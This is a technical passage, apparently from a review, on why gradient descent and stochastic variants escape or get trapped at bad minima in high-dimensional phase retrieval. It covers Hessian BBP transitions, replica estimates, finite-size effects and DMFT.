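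A smoothly capped loss, like the one Kovačević and colleagues used, could meet this condition, but there would still be a second obstacle. Montanari and Saeed's count places no condition on the curvature toward the signal, so it also includes saddles with only a few downhill directions. In phase retrieval, such saddles exist on the equator at every α. Maillard and colleagues therefore expect that the earlier theorem Montanari and Saeed build on would never give a finite threshold for phase retrieval. They got their own threshold of 7.49 by adding the curvature condition, and they believe a full proof is within reach using existing theorems.

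## How does gradient descent get past bad minima?

Gradient descent gets past bad minima because, with enough data, the ones it would get stuck in become saddle points with a single downhill direction, which leads toward the signal. Physicists first worked out this mechanism for matrix–tensor PCA. In 2020, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used simulations and an approximate calculation to show that it also operates in phase retrieval. The calculation put the critical sampling ratio for the intensity loss at α ≈ 13.8.

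### The plateau

In their runs with 16,384 unknowns, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. The runs that failed, such as those at α = 6, stayed on this plateau. At α = 12, close to the transition, runs stayed there for a long time before some escaped.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues investigated the plateau by repeating the experiment with random readings that contained no signal. The loss could then fall only through overfitting, and after a very long time it settled at a positive value. Runs on the real readings levelled off at the same value, so in its first phase gradient descent overfits the real readings just as it would overfit random ones.

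Physicists call this value of the loss the threshold energy and the minima found there threshold states, terms that come from spin glasses. In the standard spin-glass models, typical critical points have many downhill directions above the threshold energy and none below it. Descent from a random start runs out of downhill directions as it approaches this level, so it slows down and gets no further. Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan worked out these dynamics for one spin-glass model in 1993.

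Threshold states are marginal, meaning that the band of their Hessian eigenvalues starts at zero, as it does for the most numerous minima in the count by Maillard and colleagues. Any eigenvalue that drops below the band is therefore negative.

### A downhill direction appears

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tracked all the eigenvalues of the Hessian during a run with 2,048 unknowns at α = 10. While the loss was falling, the lower eigenvalues moved together. At about step 1,210 the loss reached the threshold energy, and the smallest eigenvalue separated from the rest. Gradient descent moved along its eigenvector, and the loss then dropped to zero on both the training data and new examples.

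They repeated the measurement for between 512 and 8,192 unknowns, examining the Hessian when the loss reached the threshold energy. At small α, the two smallest eigenvalues were almost equal, and neither eigenvector overlapped with the signal. Beyond a certain α, the gap between the two eigenvalues grew linearly, and the eigenvector of the smaller one clearly overlapped with the signal. The variation of this overlap between runs peaked at the same α. These are the signs of a BBP transition in a finite system. The α at the transition shifted with the number of unknowns, so these simulations could not give its value in the limit of large d.

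The reason that more data creates a downhill direction can be seen from the curvature along the signal. For the intensity loss at a point on the equator, this curvature is the average over the measurements of

16ŷ²(y*)² − 4(y*)⁴ − 4ŷ⁴,

which includes the correction for staying on the sphere. The contribution of a measurement with y* = 2 depends on the prediction:

| Prediction ŷ | Contribution to the curvature along the signal |
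|---|---|
| 0 | −64 |
| 1 | −4 |
| 2 or −2 | +128 |

If a measurement is large and the prediction is near zero, moving toward either θ* or −θ* improves the prediction, so the measurement contributes downward curvature. If the estimate already fits the measurement, either move worsens the fit, so the contribution is upward. At a random point on the equator, where ŷ and y* are independent, the average curvature along the signal is −8. If an estimate on the equator could fit every measurement perfectly, the average would be +24. At a bad minimum, the average is between these values. More data limits overfitting, which brings the average closer to −8.

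This curvature does not have to be negative for a downhill direction to exist. Suppose that the curvature is 1 along the signal and 0.1 along some other direction, with a coupling of 0.5 between them:

| | Signal | Other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other direction | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The loss curves upward along both directions, but the smaller eigenvalue of this matrix is about −0.12, so the loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvector, which has an overlap of about 0.41 with the signal. A marginal minimum has many nearly flat directions that can combine with the signal in this way.

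### The equations for the isolated eigenvalue

Write f for the second derivative of ℓ with respect to the prediction ŷ. On the unit sphere the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ − tI, where t is the average of ŷ ∂ℓ/∂ŷ.

Subtracting t moves every eigenvalue by the same amount, so it is enough to study the eigenvalues of the sum. Random matrix theory locates them with the help of an auxiliary number g. At a point λ below the band, g is the average of 1/(λ′ − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ′. It is near zero far below the band and largest at the band's lower edge. For large d, the two numbers satisfy

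λ = −1/g + α E[f/(α + gf)],

where E is the average over the pairs (ŷ, y*) at the point in question. The lower edge of the band is where

α E[(gf/(α + gf))²] = 1.

An eigenvalue whose eigenvector has an overlap with the signal satisfies a different equation:

λ = α E[(y*)² f/(α + gf)].

Without the denominator, the right-hand side would be E[(y*)²f], the curvature of the sum along the signal. The denominator replaces each f with f/(1 + gf/α), which reduces upward curvature and increases downward curvature. This happens because the eigenvector can tilt away from measurement vectors that contribute upward curvature and toward those that contribute downward curvature.

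The transition happens when this eigenvalue sits exactly at the edge of the band. Setting the two expressions for λ equal gives

α E[(1 − (y*)²) · gf/(α + gf)] = 1.

If the left-hand side exceeds 1 at the edge of the band, the eigenvalue has left the band. The reading (y*)² averages 1, so a measurement helps push the eigenvalue out if it has downward curvature and an above-average reading, or upward curvature and a below-average one. The variance of (y*)² is 2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the left-hand side is at most √(2α). Therefore, no loss function can push the eigenvalue out of the band on the equator when α is below 1/2, and no method can achieve weak recovery below that value either.

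Bonnaire and colleagues also give the eigenvector's overlap with the signal. In this notation its square is

1/(1 + αg′ E[(y* f/(α + gf))²]),

where g′ is the rate at which g changes with λ. This rate is infinite at the edge of the band, so the overlap is zero at the transition and grows steadily beyond it.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues took their version of these equations from a theorem about spectral methods by Yue Lu and Gen Li. The Hessian has the same form as the spectral method's matrix M, with each measurement weighted by −f, up to a constant. The theorem covers weights that depend on a measurement vector only through its projection on the signal. At a threshold state, the weights also depend on ŷ, which comes from an estimate that gradient descent has fitted to the same vectors. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues supported extending the theorem to this case with simulations but did not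 prove it. They also assumed that the threshold states are marginal, as in spin glasses, which fixes the edge of the band at λ = t.

### The replica calculation behind 13.8

The equations need the joint distribution of ŷ and y* at the threshold states, which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimated with the replica method.

The calculation treats the loss as the energy of a physical system and gives each estimate a probability proportional to e^{−β × loss}, where β is the inverse of a temperature. As the temperature falls to zero, the probability concentrates on minima. The properties of the system follow from the logarithm of Z, the sum of all these weights, averaged over data sets. Averaging a logarithm is hard, so physicists use the identity

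log Z = limit of (Zᵏ − 1)/k, as k tends to 0.

For a whole number k, Zᵏ describes k students that fit the same data without interacting. Its average over the data depends only on the overlaps among the students and between each student and the signal. The method computes this average for whole numbers k and then extends the formula to k = 0, a step that has no general proof.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also had to guess the pattern of overlaps. They used one-step replica symmetry breaking, which assumes that the students fall into clusters, with one overlap inside clusters and another between them. At the threshold states, the overlap with the signal and the overlap between clusters are both zero. As the temperature falls, the students in each cluster converge to the same minimum.

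The two remaining parameters are χ, which measures how far a minimum moves when disturbed slightly, and z, which selects the level of the loss. The calculation sets z to the value at which the Hessian's spectrum touches zero, which picks out the threshold states. Optimising over z would instead give the lowest loss, which gradient descent does not reach.

For each measurement, let h be the prediction that the student would make if it had not adapted to that measurement. For a given y*, the calculation gives h a probability density proportional to

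exp(−h²/2 − (z/2)V), where V = min over ŷ of [(h − ŷ)²/χ + ℓ(ŷ, y*)].

The actual prediction is the ŷ that attains this minimum, a compromise between staying near h and fitting the reading. With χ = 1 and y* = 1, the intensity loss moves a prediction of 0.5 to about 0.88. At such a minimum, f is at least −2/χ. This bound gives the band a sharp lower edge at the threshold states, even though the intensity loss has no such limit at a random start.

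Putting this distribution into the equations for the isolated eigenvalue gives a transition at α ≈ 13.8. Because this value is finite, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues argued that gradient descent may not need the logarithmic factors in earlier theorems.

In 1,000 simulations on shuffled readings, each with 2,048 unknowns, the loss plateaued close to, but not exactly at, the value the replica results predicted for the threshold states. The first four moments of the distribution agreed well. An exact answer may require a more complex pattern of clusters within clusters.

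In later work on the normalised loss with a = 1, Bonnaire and colleagues obtained 6.9 from the same one-step approximation and 6.55 from pairs taken directly from simulated threshold states, a difference of about 5 per cent. Maillard and colleagues report that the one-step approximation can be wrong even qualitatively about the distribution of the pairs and the Hessian's spectrum. The figure of 13.8 is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

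### Minima with higher loss become unstable first

Maillard and colleagues replaced the replica step with their count of minima. For each value of the loss, the count gives the distribution of the pairs at the most numerous minima with that loss. They put this distribution into the equations for the isolated eigenvalue, so they could calculate separately when minima with high, typical and low loss become unstable. They call this the BBP–Kac–Rice method. For the normalised loss with a = 0.01, it gives the following sequence on the equator as α grows:

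| What happens on the equator | α |
|---|---|
| The highest-loss minima become unstable | 2.76 |
| The most numerous minima become unstable | between 2.76 and 4.39, probably near 4.0 |
| The lowest-loss minima become unstable | 4.39 |
| The count of minima itself turns negative | 7.49 |

Maillard and colleagues mark the threshold for the most numerous minima on their phase diagram but don't give its numerical value. The figure of 4.0 comes from Bonnaire and colleagues, who estimated it for the same loss using a finite-size analysis. Maillard and colleagues show this estimate alongside their own threshold.

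Low-loss minima last longest because they fit the readings better, and each well-fitted reading adds upward curvature along the signal.

The count stays positive up to 7.49 because the formula misses single negative eigenvalues outside the band, so it mostly counts saddles between 4.39 and 7.49.

This narrows the range in which gradient descent succeeds while exponentially many bad minima remain. Maillard and colleagues describe such a range as ending well before 7.49. By their instability calculation, typical minima at every loss value have become unstable by 4.39. For this loss function, success and bad minima therefore coexist on the equator only from about 4.0 to 4.39. The calculation does not cover rarer minima that are more stable than the typical ones at the same loss value, and these could extend the range.

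### Do the success rates agree?

If the most numerous minima are the ones that trap gradient descent, the algorithm should start to succeed when those minima become unstable. Maillard and colleagues tested this in simulations with 512 unknowns, using runs first held on the equator. They counted a run as successful if the absolute value of its final overlap exceeded 0.99, and defined the transition as the range of α where 30 to 70 per cent of runs succeeded.

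For a = 0.01, the simulated transition agreed very well with the predicted instability of the most numerous minima and lay far below 7.49. The agreement is weaker for other losses:

| Loss | Predicted instability | Where gradient descent starts to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised, a = 0.01 | Near 4.0 | Close to the prediction |
| Normalised, a = 0.1 | 4.65, from simulated threshold states | About 4.5 |
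| Normalised, a = 1 | 5.94 from the count; 6.55 from simulated threshold states; 6.9 from replicas | 4.15 to 5.20 with 512 unknowns; about 5.5 from several sizes |
| Intensity | 13.8, from replicas | Mostly before 7, without first holding runs on the equator |

For a = 1, the success rate rises gradually with α, so Maillard and colleagues doubt that their definition of the transition suits this case. They give more weight to the estimate of about 5.5, which Bonnaire and colleagues obtained by comparing success rates for 512, 1,024 and 2,048 unknowns. That estimate is within about 8 per cent of 5.94, but 16 per cent below the 6.55 that Bonnaire and colleagues calculated. They suggest that strong finite-size effects may explain the remaining difference.

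The gap between predicted and simulated results is largest for the intensity loss. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues ran between 500 and 125,000 simulations at each size, with 32 to 8,192 unknowns, and most runs succeeded once α reached about 7, roughly half the predicted value. They could not explain the difference. Bonnaire and colleagues later attributed it to a downhill direction that exists early in the descent and helps only when d is finite.

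### Why the largest basins decide

The prediction concerns the most numerous minima, but where a random start ends up depends on the total volume of each kind's basins. The number of minima of a given kind and the volume of a single basin both change exponentially with d. A random start therefore ends at the kind with the largest product of the two, except with exponentially small probability.

The most numerous minima capture the most random starts if all basins are about the same size, and Maillard and colleagues note that their hypothesis would hold if basin size did not depend on the loss. But a small difference in width could reverse the result. Suppose there are 10,000 unknowns, and the complexity is 0.007 for one kind of minimum and 0.005 for another. The first kind is then e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as numerous. Volume in 10,000 dimensions grows as the 10,000th power of width,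 so if the second kind's basins were 0.3 per cent wider, each would have about e³⁰ times the volume. The second kind would then capture nearly all the random starts.

The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, since nobody can calculate these volumes for phase retrieval. Gradient descent stops at minima that closely match the predictions for the most numerous ones. The success rates for a = 0.01 also support the hypothesis, since the lowest-loss and highest-loss minima become unstable at different values of α. This evidence comes from problems with 512 unknowns and a few loss functions, and it would not reveal a small difference between the loss of typical minima and the loss of those with the largest basins.

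### After leaving the equator

Gradient descent can leave the threshold states if they have a downhill direction, but it could still get trapped at a higher overlap with the signal. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues assumed that recovery begins where the threshold states become unstable. In the simulations by Maillard and colleagues that started on the equator, every run that gained a lasting overlap with the signal recovered it completely. This supports the assumption for the losses and sizes they tested.

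Warm starts, which already have some overlap with the signal, are a harder test. Maillard and colleagues first held runs at an overlap above zero, then compared the α at which gradient descent began to succeed with the α at which the most numerous minima at that overlap were predicted to become unstable. As the starting overlap increased, gradient descent began to succeed at α increasingly far below the prediction.

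Part of the gap comes from using the starting overlap in the comparison. Except at small α, the failed runs drifted toward the signal and became trapped at a higher overlap, where the threshold is different. Maillard and colleagues therefore replotted the results using the average final overlap of the failed runs. This moved the simulated boundary to larger α, but it was still clearly below the predicted one.

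## Why do finite-size runs succeed with less data than the theory predicts?

Gradient descent starts with a downhill direction toward the signal, but that direction later disappears. With infinitely many unknowns, a random start has zero overlap with the signal, so there is no overlap to amplify before then. With a few thousand unknowns, the overlap starts small but often grows enough for the run to leave the equator, where the bad minima are. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2025) established this in *The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization* by following the Hessian during descent. The thresholds for the normalised loss with a = 1 come from the 2024 preprint of the same work, *From Zero to Hero*.

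### The Hessian at a random start

At a random start, ŷ and y* are independent normal variables, so theorists can solve the equations for the isolated eigenvalue without replicas or simulated minima.

With unlimited data and a = 1, the curvature on the sphere is about −5.0 along the signal and zero in every direction along the equator, where the population loss is constant. A finite data set spreads those zeros into a band of positive and negative eigenvalues, and if the band is wide enough it hides the signal's eigenvalue. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this eigenvalue leaves the band at α ≈ 1.13. Above that value, the eigenvector of the lowest eigenvalue has a nonzero overlap with the signal, and the magnitude of the overlap grows with α.

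A random start has downhill directions for every α because the eigenvalues of the Hessian average zero there. When α reaches 1.13, the steepest of these directions starts to contain information about the signal.

AMP recovers the signal exactly above α ≈ 1.13, but this threshold agrees with the Hessian's only by coincidence. The Hessian's threshold is for partial alignment at the starting point and, unlike AMP's, depends on the loss. For the normalised loss with a = 0.1, it is about 2.16.

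### How the direction disappears

As gradient descent lowers the loss, the predictions ŷ² move toward the readings, and each well-fitted reading adds upward curvature along the signal. With a = 1, the average curvature along the signal would rise from −5.0 at a random start to about +5.2 if an estimate on the equator could fit every reading. Overfitting produces part of this rise, and at some point the isolated eigenvalue returns to the band. Its eigenvector then has no overlap with the signal in the limit of large d.

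The time at which this happens depends on α. Just above 1.13 the direction disappears almost at once. At α ≈ 5.05 it lasts until a descent time of about 3, and the lifetime grows without limit as α approaches 6.55. Above 6.55, even the threshold states, the high-loss minima where descent from a random start gets stuck, have a downhill direction toward the signal. This gives three regimes in the limit of large d:

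| α (normalised loss, a = 1) | Lowest eigenvector at a random start | Lowest eigenvector at the threshold states | Gradient descent from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.13 | Unrelated to the signal | Unrelated to the signal | Gets stuck |
| 1.13 to 6.55 | Partly aligned with the signal | Unrelated to the signal | Gets stuck |
| Above 6.55 | Partly aligned with the signal | Partly aligned, and downhill | Finds the signal |

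The upper boundary is less certain than the lower one because calculating it requires the distribution of ŷ and y* after a long descent. The replica method gives 6.9, while simulations give 6.55. Bonnaire and colleagues checked the simulation-based estimate with hundreds of runs at d = 8,192 and obtained the same value. They also tested the simulation procedure on random starts, where it reproduced the exact answer of 1.13.

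In the middle regime, descent moves the estimate from a place where the curvature indicates roughly where the signal lies to a place where the curvature gives no information about it. The width of this regime depends on the loss. With a = 0.1 it runs from 2.16 to 4.65, so a smaller a makes the starting point worse and the threshold states better.

### Why the number of unknowns matters

While the downhill direction exists, the overlap grows from its starting size of about 1/√d roughly as

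|q(t)| ≈ e^{ct}/√d,

where c depends on the curvature at the start. The overlap reaches a size that does not shrink with d after a time of about (log d)/(2c).

Suppose that c = 1 and that the direction disappears at time 3. These round numbers are illustrative, since the real growth rate varies with α and changes during the descent.

| Unknowns, d | Typical starting overlap | Overlap at time 3 | Time for e^{ct}/√d to reach 1 |
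|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 6.9 |

With a thousand unknowns, the estimate is well away from the equator by the time the descent direction disappears, whereas with a million it is still almost orthogonal to the signal and gets stuck. This thousandfold increase in d only doubles the time needed to leave the equator, so the larger run would also succeed if the direction lasted slightly longer.

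The formula also indicates how large d must be for the infinite-size theory to apply. If the direction lasts for a time T, its effect is negligible only when √d is much larger than e^{cT}, so d must be much larger than e^{2cT}. For cT = 3, d must be much larger than about 400, which is easy to simulate, but for cT = 10 it must be much larger than about 500 million. Maillard and colleagues also say that, for some α, the dimension must grow exponentially with time for a simulation to match the limit.

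Bonnaire and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a single run that had 2,048 unknowns at α = 3.1, less than half the predicted threshold. A typical starting overlap at this size is 0.022. The loss fell quickly and then levelled off, by which time the overlap had grown to about 0.4 in absolute value. The plateau still had one downhill direction toward the signal. Gradient descent spent most of the run there, then followed that direction and ended at −θ*, which is as good an answer as θ*. Another run with less data, 256 unknowns at α = 2, ended at a bad minimum. Its curvature toward the signal was negative at the start and positive at the end.

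### Holding runs on the equator

They then measured how often gradient descent succeeds from random starts with d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 unknowns. Each run took 9,000 log₂ d steps (81,000 at the smallest size and 99,000 at the largest) and counted as a success if |q| ended at 0.99 or more. Runs succeeded at α well below 6.55.

These success rates also showed no sign of a common threshold. If a sharp transition exists in the limit, curves of success rate against α should become steeper as d grows and cross near one value of α. The curves for random starts did not clearly cross. In runs with 256 to 8,192 unknowns, the α needed for any given success rate kept rising in proportion to log d, which is consistent with the formula for the overlap. Simulations of this kind cannot determine where the rise ends.

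To remove the effect, Bonnaire and colleagues introduced the two-stage procedure that Maillard and colleagues later adopted. For the first 60,000 steps, they keep the overlap at zero by subtracting the estimate's component along the signal after each step. They then run ordinary gradient descent.

During the first stage, the early downhill direction disappears before the run can follow it. In the limit of infinite d the constraint makes no difference, because the overlap stays at zero for any fixed time anyway. A finite run with the constraint should therefore behave more like the infinite-size theory than an ordinary run does. The method works only in simulations, because the experimenter has to know the signal to subtract it.

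With the constraint, the success curves for the three sizes came together at α ≈ 5.5. The experiment's settings do not seem to explain the remaining gap to 6.55. A step size ten times smaller, with ten times as many steps, moved the transition only to about 5.65. Holding the runs longer made no difference once the first stage exceeded 30,000 steps. One weakness is that the held estimate is not exactly a minimum. The gradient is close to zero in every direction except the signal's, where a small component may remain and push the run off the equator after release. Bonnaire and colleagues checked that the Hessian at these points has the properties they expected of threshold states, including a band of eigenvalues that starts at zero.

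With a = 0.1, the held runs came much closer to the prediction, and the success rates from random starts again drifted with log d.

### Starting from the informative direction

If the best information is available at the start, an algorithm can use it before taking any steps. Bonnaire and colleagues computed the Hessian at a random point, took the eigenvector of its lowest eigenvalue, and started gradient descent from that eigenvector, which is a form of spectral initialisation.

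| Start | Where runs recover the signal (normalised loss, a = 1) |
|---|---|
| Random | Well below 6.55, at an α that rises with log d |
| Random, then held on the equator | About 5.5 |
| Lowest eigenvector of the Hessian | About 2.14 |

Between α ≈ 1.13 and 2.14, runs started from the eigenvector achieved only weak recovery. They ended with a clear overlap with the signal but did not reach it, so bad minima must exist away from the equator at these values of α. Above 2.14, the runs recovered the signal exactly.

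The overlap of this starting point does not shrink as d grows, so gradient descent does not need a time that grows like log d to build up overlap before it gets trapped. The advantage over a random start should therefore persist in the limit of infinite d, unlike the early successes of random starts. In the middle regime, for example at α = 4, the equator still has stable bad minima, and gradient descent from a random start would fail at infinite size, but computing a single eigenvector for the starting point is enough to avoid those minima.

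Mondelli and Montanari's matrix works better than the Hessian here, with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1.13. Its weights depend only on the readings, while the Hessian's also depend on the predictions ŷ of a random estimate, which contain no information about the signal. Even so, 2.14 is close to the roughly 2.1 that Stojnic reports for established gradient methods with spectral starts.

### Transitions that begin early

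The size effect in gradient descent is about time, but an eigenvector can also become informative earlier than the theory predicts in a single finite matrix. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, studied when this happens. They took a random symmetric matrix, added a signal of strength s in the direction of a unit vector v, and asked when the leading eigenvector starts to align with v.

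In the usual BBP transition, the overlap between the two starts at zero and grows smoothly. The reason lies in a formula for the squared overlap,

1/(s²G), where G is the average of 1/(λ − λ′)² over the band's eigenvalues λ′,

and λ is the isolated eigenvalue. At the transition λ sits at the edge of the band. If many eigenvalues crowd against the edge, G is infinite there and the overlap is zero. Suppose instead that the density of eigenvalues falls to zero as xᵏ, where x is the distance from the edge. The usual case is k = 1/2. If k is greater than 1, so few eigenvalues lie near the edge that G is finite, and the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value at the transition.

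A thin edge also has a large effect on finite matrices. A matrix with d eigenvalues has none in the region where the theory predicts fewer than one, so its largest noise eigenvalue typically falls short of the theoretical edge by about d^{−1/(k+1)}. For k = 2 and ignoring constants, this gap is 0.1 for a thousand unknowns and 0.01 for a million. In the usual case, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates on the much smaller scale of d^{−2/3}, which is 0.01 for a thousand unknowns and 0.0001 for a million. The signal's eigenvalue can lie in the gap left by a thin edge. It is then the largest eigenvalue of the actual matrix, and its eigenvector overlaps substantially with the signal, even though the signal strength is below the transition predicted by the infinite-size theory.

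Bocchi and colleagues confirmed the scaling with 10,000 simulated matrices per setting, in two families with k = 2. They also found large differences between matrices drawn with the same parameters, because the size of the gap varies. Near such a transition, a spectral method can succeed on one data set and fail on another of the same size.

One of the two families consists of weighted sums of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, like the Hessian in phase retrieval. Bocchi and colleagues add the signal separately, whereas in phase retrieval it enters through the weights, but the equations for the isolated eigenvalue still show which kind of transition occurs at a random start. The second derivative of the normalised loss approaches its lower limit of −4 only for extremely large readings, so the edge of the band can be thin when data are scarce. With a = 1, the edge is thin only below α ≈ 0.97, so the transition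 at 1.13 is continuous, though not by much. With a = 2, the edge stays thin up to α ≈ 2.4, and the equations give a jump in overlap from 0 to about 0.34 at α ≈ 1.69. The border between the two kinds of transition lies near a = 1.1.

A discontinuous transition therefore does not cause the early successes with a = 1. For losses with larger a, both effects could be present at once, but nobody has yet tested this in gradient descent.

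### Reading simulations of an infinite-size theory

The theory and the simulations take two limits in opposite orders. The theory first lets d go to infinity at a fixed time and then lets the time grow. A simulation fixes d and runs for tens of thousands of steps, far longer than the time of order log d that the overlap needs to grow. When the order matters, as it does in the middle regime, the theory doesn't predict what happens at the size of the simulation, so a simulation that succeeds below the predicted threshold doesn't refute it.

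Running somewhat larger simulations does little to settle the matter. The runs cover 256 to 8,192 unknowns, a 32-fold range, and another 32-fold increase would require 262,144 unknowns. A batch of 100 runs already took between fifteen minutes and sixteen hours, depending on size, α and type of start. A more useful check is to plot the success rates at several sizes and see whether the curves cross. If they keep moving with log d, the apparent threshold is specific to the sizes tested. In that case, a modified run that suppresses the suspected cause, such as the one held on the equator, gives better evidence about the large-d limit than a larger ordinary run.

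The early downhill direction is a plausible reason why simulations with the intensity loss succeed at about half the replica value of 13.8, but the evidence for this explanation does not yet cover that loss. The calculation by Bonnaire and colleagues at the random start needs a band with a sharp lower edge, which the intensity loss does not have there, and they ran the equator test only on normalised losses. Errors in the one-step replica approximation could also account for part of the gap.

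The finite-size threshold is usually the relevant one in practical problems. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 unknowns, only slightly more than the largest of these simulations. If its measurements were Gaussian, gradient descent from a random start should therefore succeed at values of α where the infinite-size theory predicts failure.

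## Does randomness in the algorithm help?

Randomness helps if the algorithm also reuses its measurements. In one set of experiments with 1,000 unknowns, α = 3 and a starting overlap of 0.2, gradient descent on the intensity loss recovered the signal in 9 per cent of runs. A version that worked on a slowly changing random half of the measurements recovered it in 99 per cent. From a random start in high dimension, an algorithm that uses each measurement only once needs on the order of d log d measurements to leave the equator, so it can't succeed with so little data.

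### Ways to add noise

Gradient descent has no randomness after its starting point, since every step uses all the measurements. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks, estimates the gradient from a random batch of the data. *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes* (Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová, 2021) compared gradient descent with three noisy algorithms that reuse the data. The table also includes online SGD, which does not reuse data.

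| Algorithm | What is random at each step | Reuses data? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Nothing | Yes |
| Multi-pass SGD | Each measurement joins the batch with probability b, independently of earlier steps | Yes |
| Persistent SGD | The batch holds a fraction b of the measurements on average, but its members change slowly | Yes |
| Langevin dynamics | The step uses all the measurements and adds a Gaussian kick, whose size depends on a temperature | Yes |
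| Online SGD | The step uses one new measurement, then discards it | No |

Persistent SGD has a second parameter, the persistence time τ, which is how long a measurement typically stays out of the batch, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With b = 0.5, τ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, a measurement alternates between about 100 steps in the batch and about 100 steps out of it. In multi-pass SGD with the same b, each stretch lasts about two steps.

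### Recovery at two to three measurements per unknown

Mignacco and colleagues kept the estimate on a sphere and ran each algorithm 500 times, with new data each time. The 9 and 99 per cent are the shares of runs whose training loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷ by time 1,000, which is 100,000 steps. For multi-pass SGD, the share was 30 per cent. Gradient descent spent long periods on plateaus, with occasional jumps, whereas persistent SGD did not stay in one region for long.

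A likely reason is that the signal fits every measurement, so it minimises the loss on every batch. At a bad minimum, the gradients from individual measurements point in different directions and cancel only in the full sum, so the estimate moves when half of the measurements are removed.

Mignacco and colleagues tried batch fractions from 0.01 to 1 and persistence times from 0.05 to 5, and intermediate values of both worked best, so more noise is not always better. If the persistence time is too short, runs get trapped close to the signal, much as gradient descent does. If it is too long, the estimate cannot improve until the batch changes.

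Langevin dynamics also worked best at an intermediate temperature, but its noise continues even at the signal, so the experimenters had to switch it off at time 700. If the measurements are noiseless, the noise in SGD fades on its own, because every measurement's gradient is zero at the signal.

The experiments also included random starts at α = 2.5, with four values of d, the number of unknowns, from 100 to 2,500. Persistent SGD reached the signal at all four sizes, in a time consistent with log d growth. Gradient descent stayed on a plateau whose overlap with the signal fell as d grew, and at comparable sizes it needs α of about 6 to succeed. These runs show that persistent SGD has a large advantage at practical sizes, but they do not locate a threshold for infinite d, because a random start with a few thousand unknowns already has some overlap and noise might just amplify it more effectively.

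### A closer start is not always better

Starting closer to the signal did not guarantee a better result. Mignacco and colleagues fixed one data set with α = 2 and ran gradient descent from 50 starting points at each of three average overlaps with the signal: 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. By time 10, every run in the 0.8 group had recovered the signal. In the other two groups, some runs that started above 0.6 were stuck, while some that started below 0.6 had already succeeded. Some runs in these two groups climbed to an overlap of 0.8, where the third group had started, and then got stuck there.

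The overlap therefore does not determine how a run continues, even on a fixed landscape. An estimate that reached an overlap of 0.8 by descent has adapted to the measurements, unlike a random point with the same overlap. The comparison is between individual runs, so it does not show that a worse start improves the average success rate.

### What dynamical mean-field theory tracks

To check that these results were not peculiar to 1,000 unknowns, Mignacco and colleagues used dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method from the physics of disordered systems. It replaces the d coordinates of the estimate with the history of one typical prediction, ŷ(t). As d grows, the predictions for different measurements behave like independent copies of the same random process. Three influences act on it:

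- the pull of its own reading, whenever that measurement is in the batch
- a random force, which sums up the effect of all the other measurements
- a memory term, because each past pull on the estimate changed the rest of the system, and that change acts back on the prediction later.

The strength of the random force and the memory depend on averages over the process itself. The calculation therefore starts with a guess, simulates many copies of ŷ(t), recomputes the averages and repeats until they stop changing. This gives deterministic curves for the overlap and the loss over time. For AMP, the theory needs to track only one number per round because the Onsager corrections cancel the memory. Gradient methods have no such correction, so the theory must keep the whole history.

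The predicted curves agreed very well with simulations of gradient descent, persistent SGD and Langevin dynamics, but all these simulations started at overlaps of 0.5 or more, while the comparison between 9 and 99 per cent started at 0.2. DMFT also describes only times that stay fixed as d grows. These are too short for the algorithm to leave the equator, so from a random start DMFT predicts zero overlap at all times.

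Mignacco and colleagues did not prove their equations. In *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, Fan and Wang (2026) proved a DMFT description of SGD with batches much smaller than the data set, over any fixed number of epochs. An epoch is the number of steps in which the algorithm uses each measurement once on average. In their limit, the number of times the algorithm uses a measurement follows a Poisson distribution. After one epoch with batches of one, about 37 per cent of the measurements are unused, 37 per cent have been used once and 18 per cent twice.

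This unevenness keeps SGD different from gradient descent even as d goes to infinity, if the step size is large enough. With a batch size of one and measurement vectors of length about √d, the step size must be of order 1/d. With much smaller steps, SGD follows gradient flow, which agrees with the simulations of Mignacco and colleagues.

Fan and Wang also found that Gaussian noise is not always a good substitute for the randomness of SGD. They compared SGD with a standard diffusion approximation. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) also describes the high-dimensional limit of this approximation. When the neuron had a sine activation, SGD reached minima with a higher overlap than the diffusion did, and the difference remained after a final stage of noise-free descent. With a tanh activation, the difference disappeared during that stage.

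Their theorem does not cover the usual phase retrieval losses because, like Montanari and Saeed's, it requires the loss to have a bounded second derivative with respect to the prediction. A smoothly capped loss could qualify, but the theorem would still imply zero overlap from a random start after any fixed number of epochs.

### Using each measurement once

Online SGD uses a new measurement at each step, independent of the current estimate, so its average step is a gradient step on the population loss, which has no bad minima. The difficulty is that the slope is weak near the equator, where the estimate is nearly orthogonal to the signal.

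Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath showed in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020) that the amount of data online SGD needs depends on the information exponent, which is 2 for phase retrieval because the slope is proportional to q. The exponent can also be found from the readings (y*)². The average of y*(y*)² is zero, so there is no linear signal, but the average of ((y*)² − 1)(y*)² is 2, so there is a quadratic one.

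A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Take online SGD on the sphere with the intensity loss and step size η. Near the equator, one step has two average effects on the overlap:

- The slope of the population loss increases q by 8ηq.
- The step also moves the estimate a distance of about η√(192d), mostly in directions unrelated to the signal. Returning the estimate to the sphere then reduces q by about 96η²d·q.

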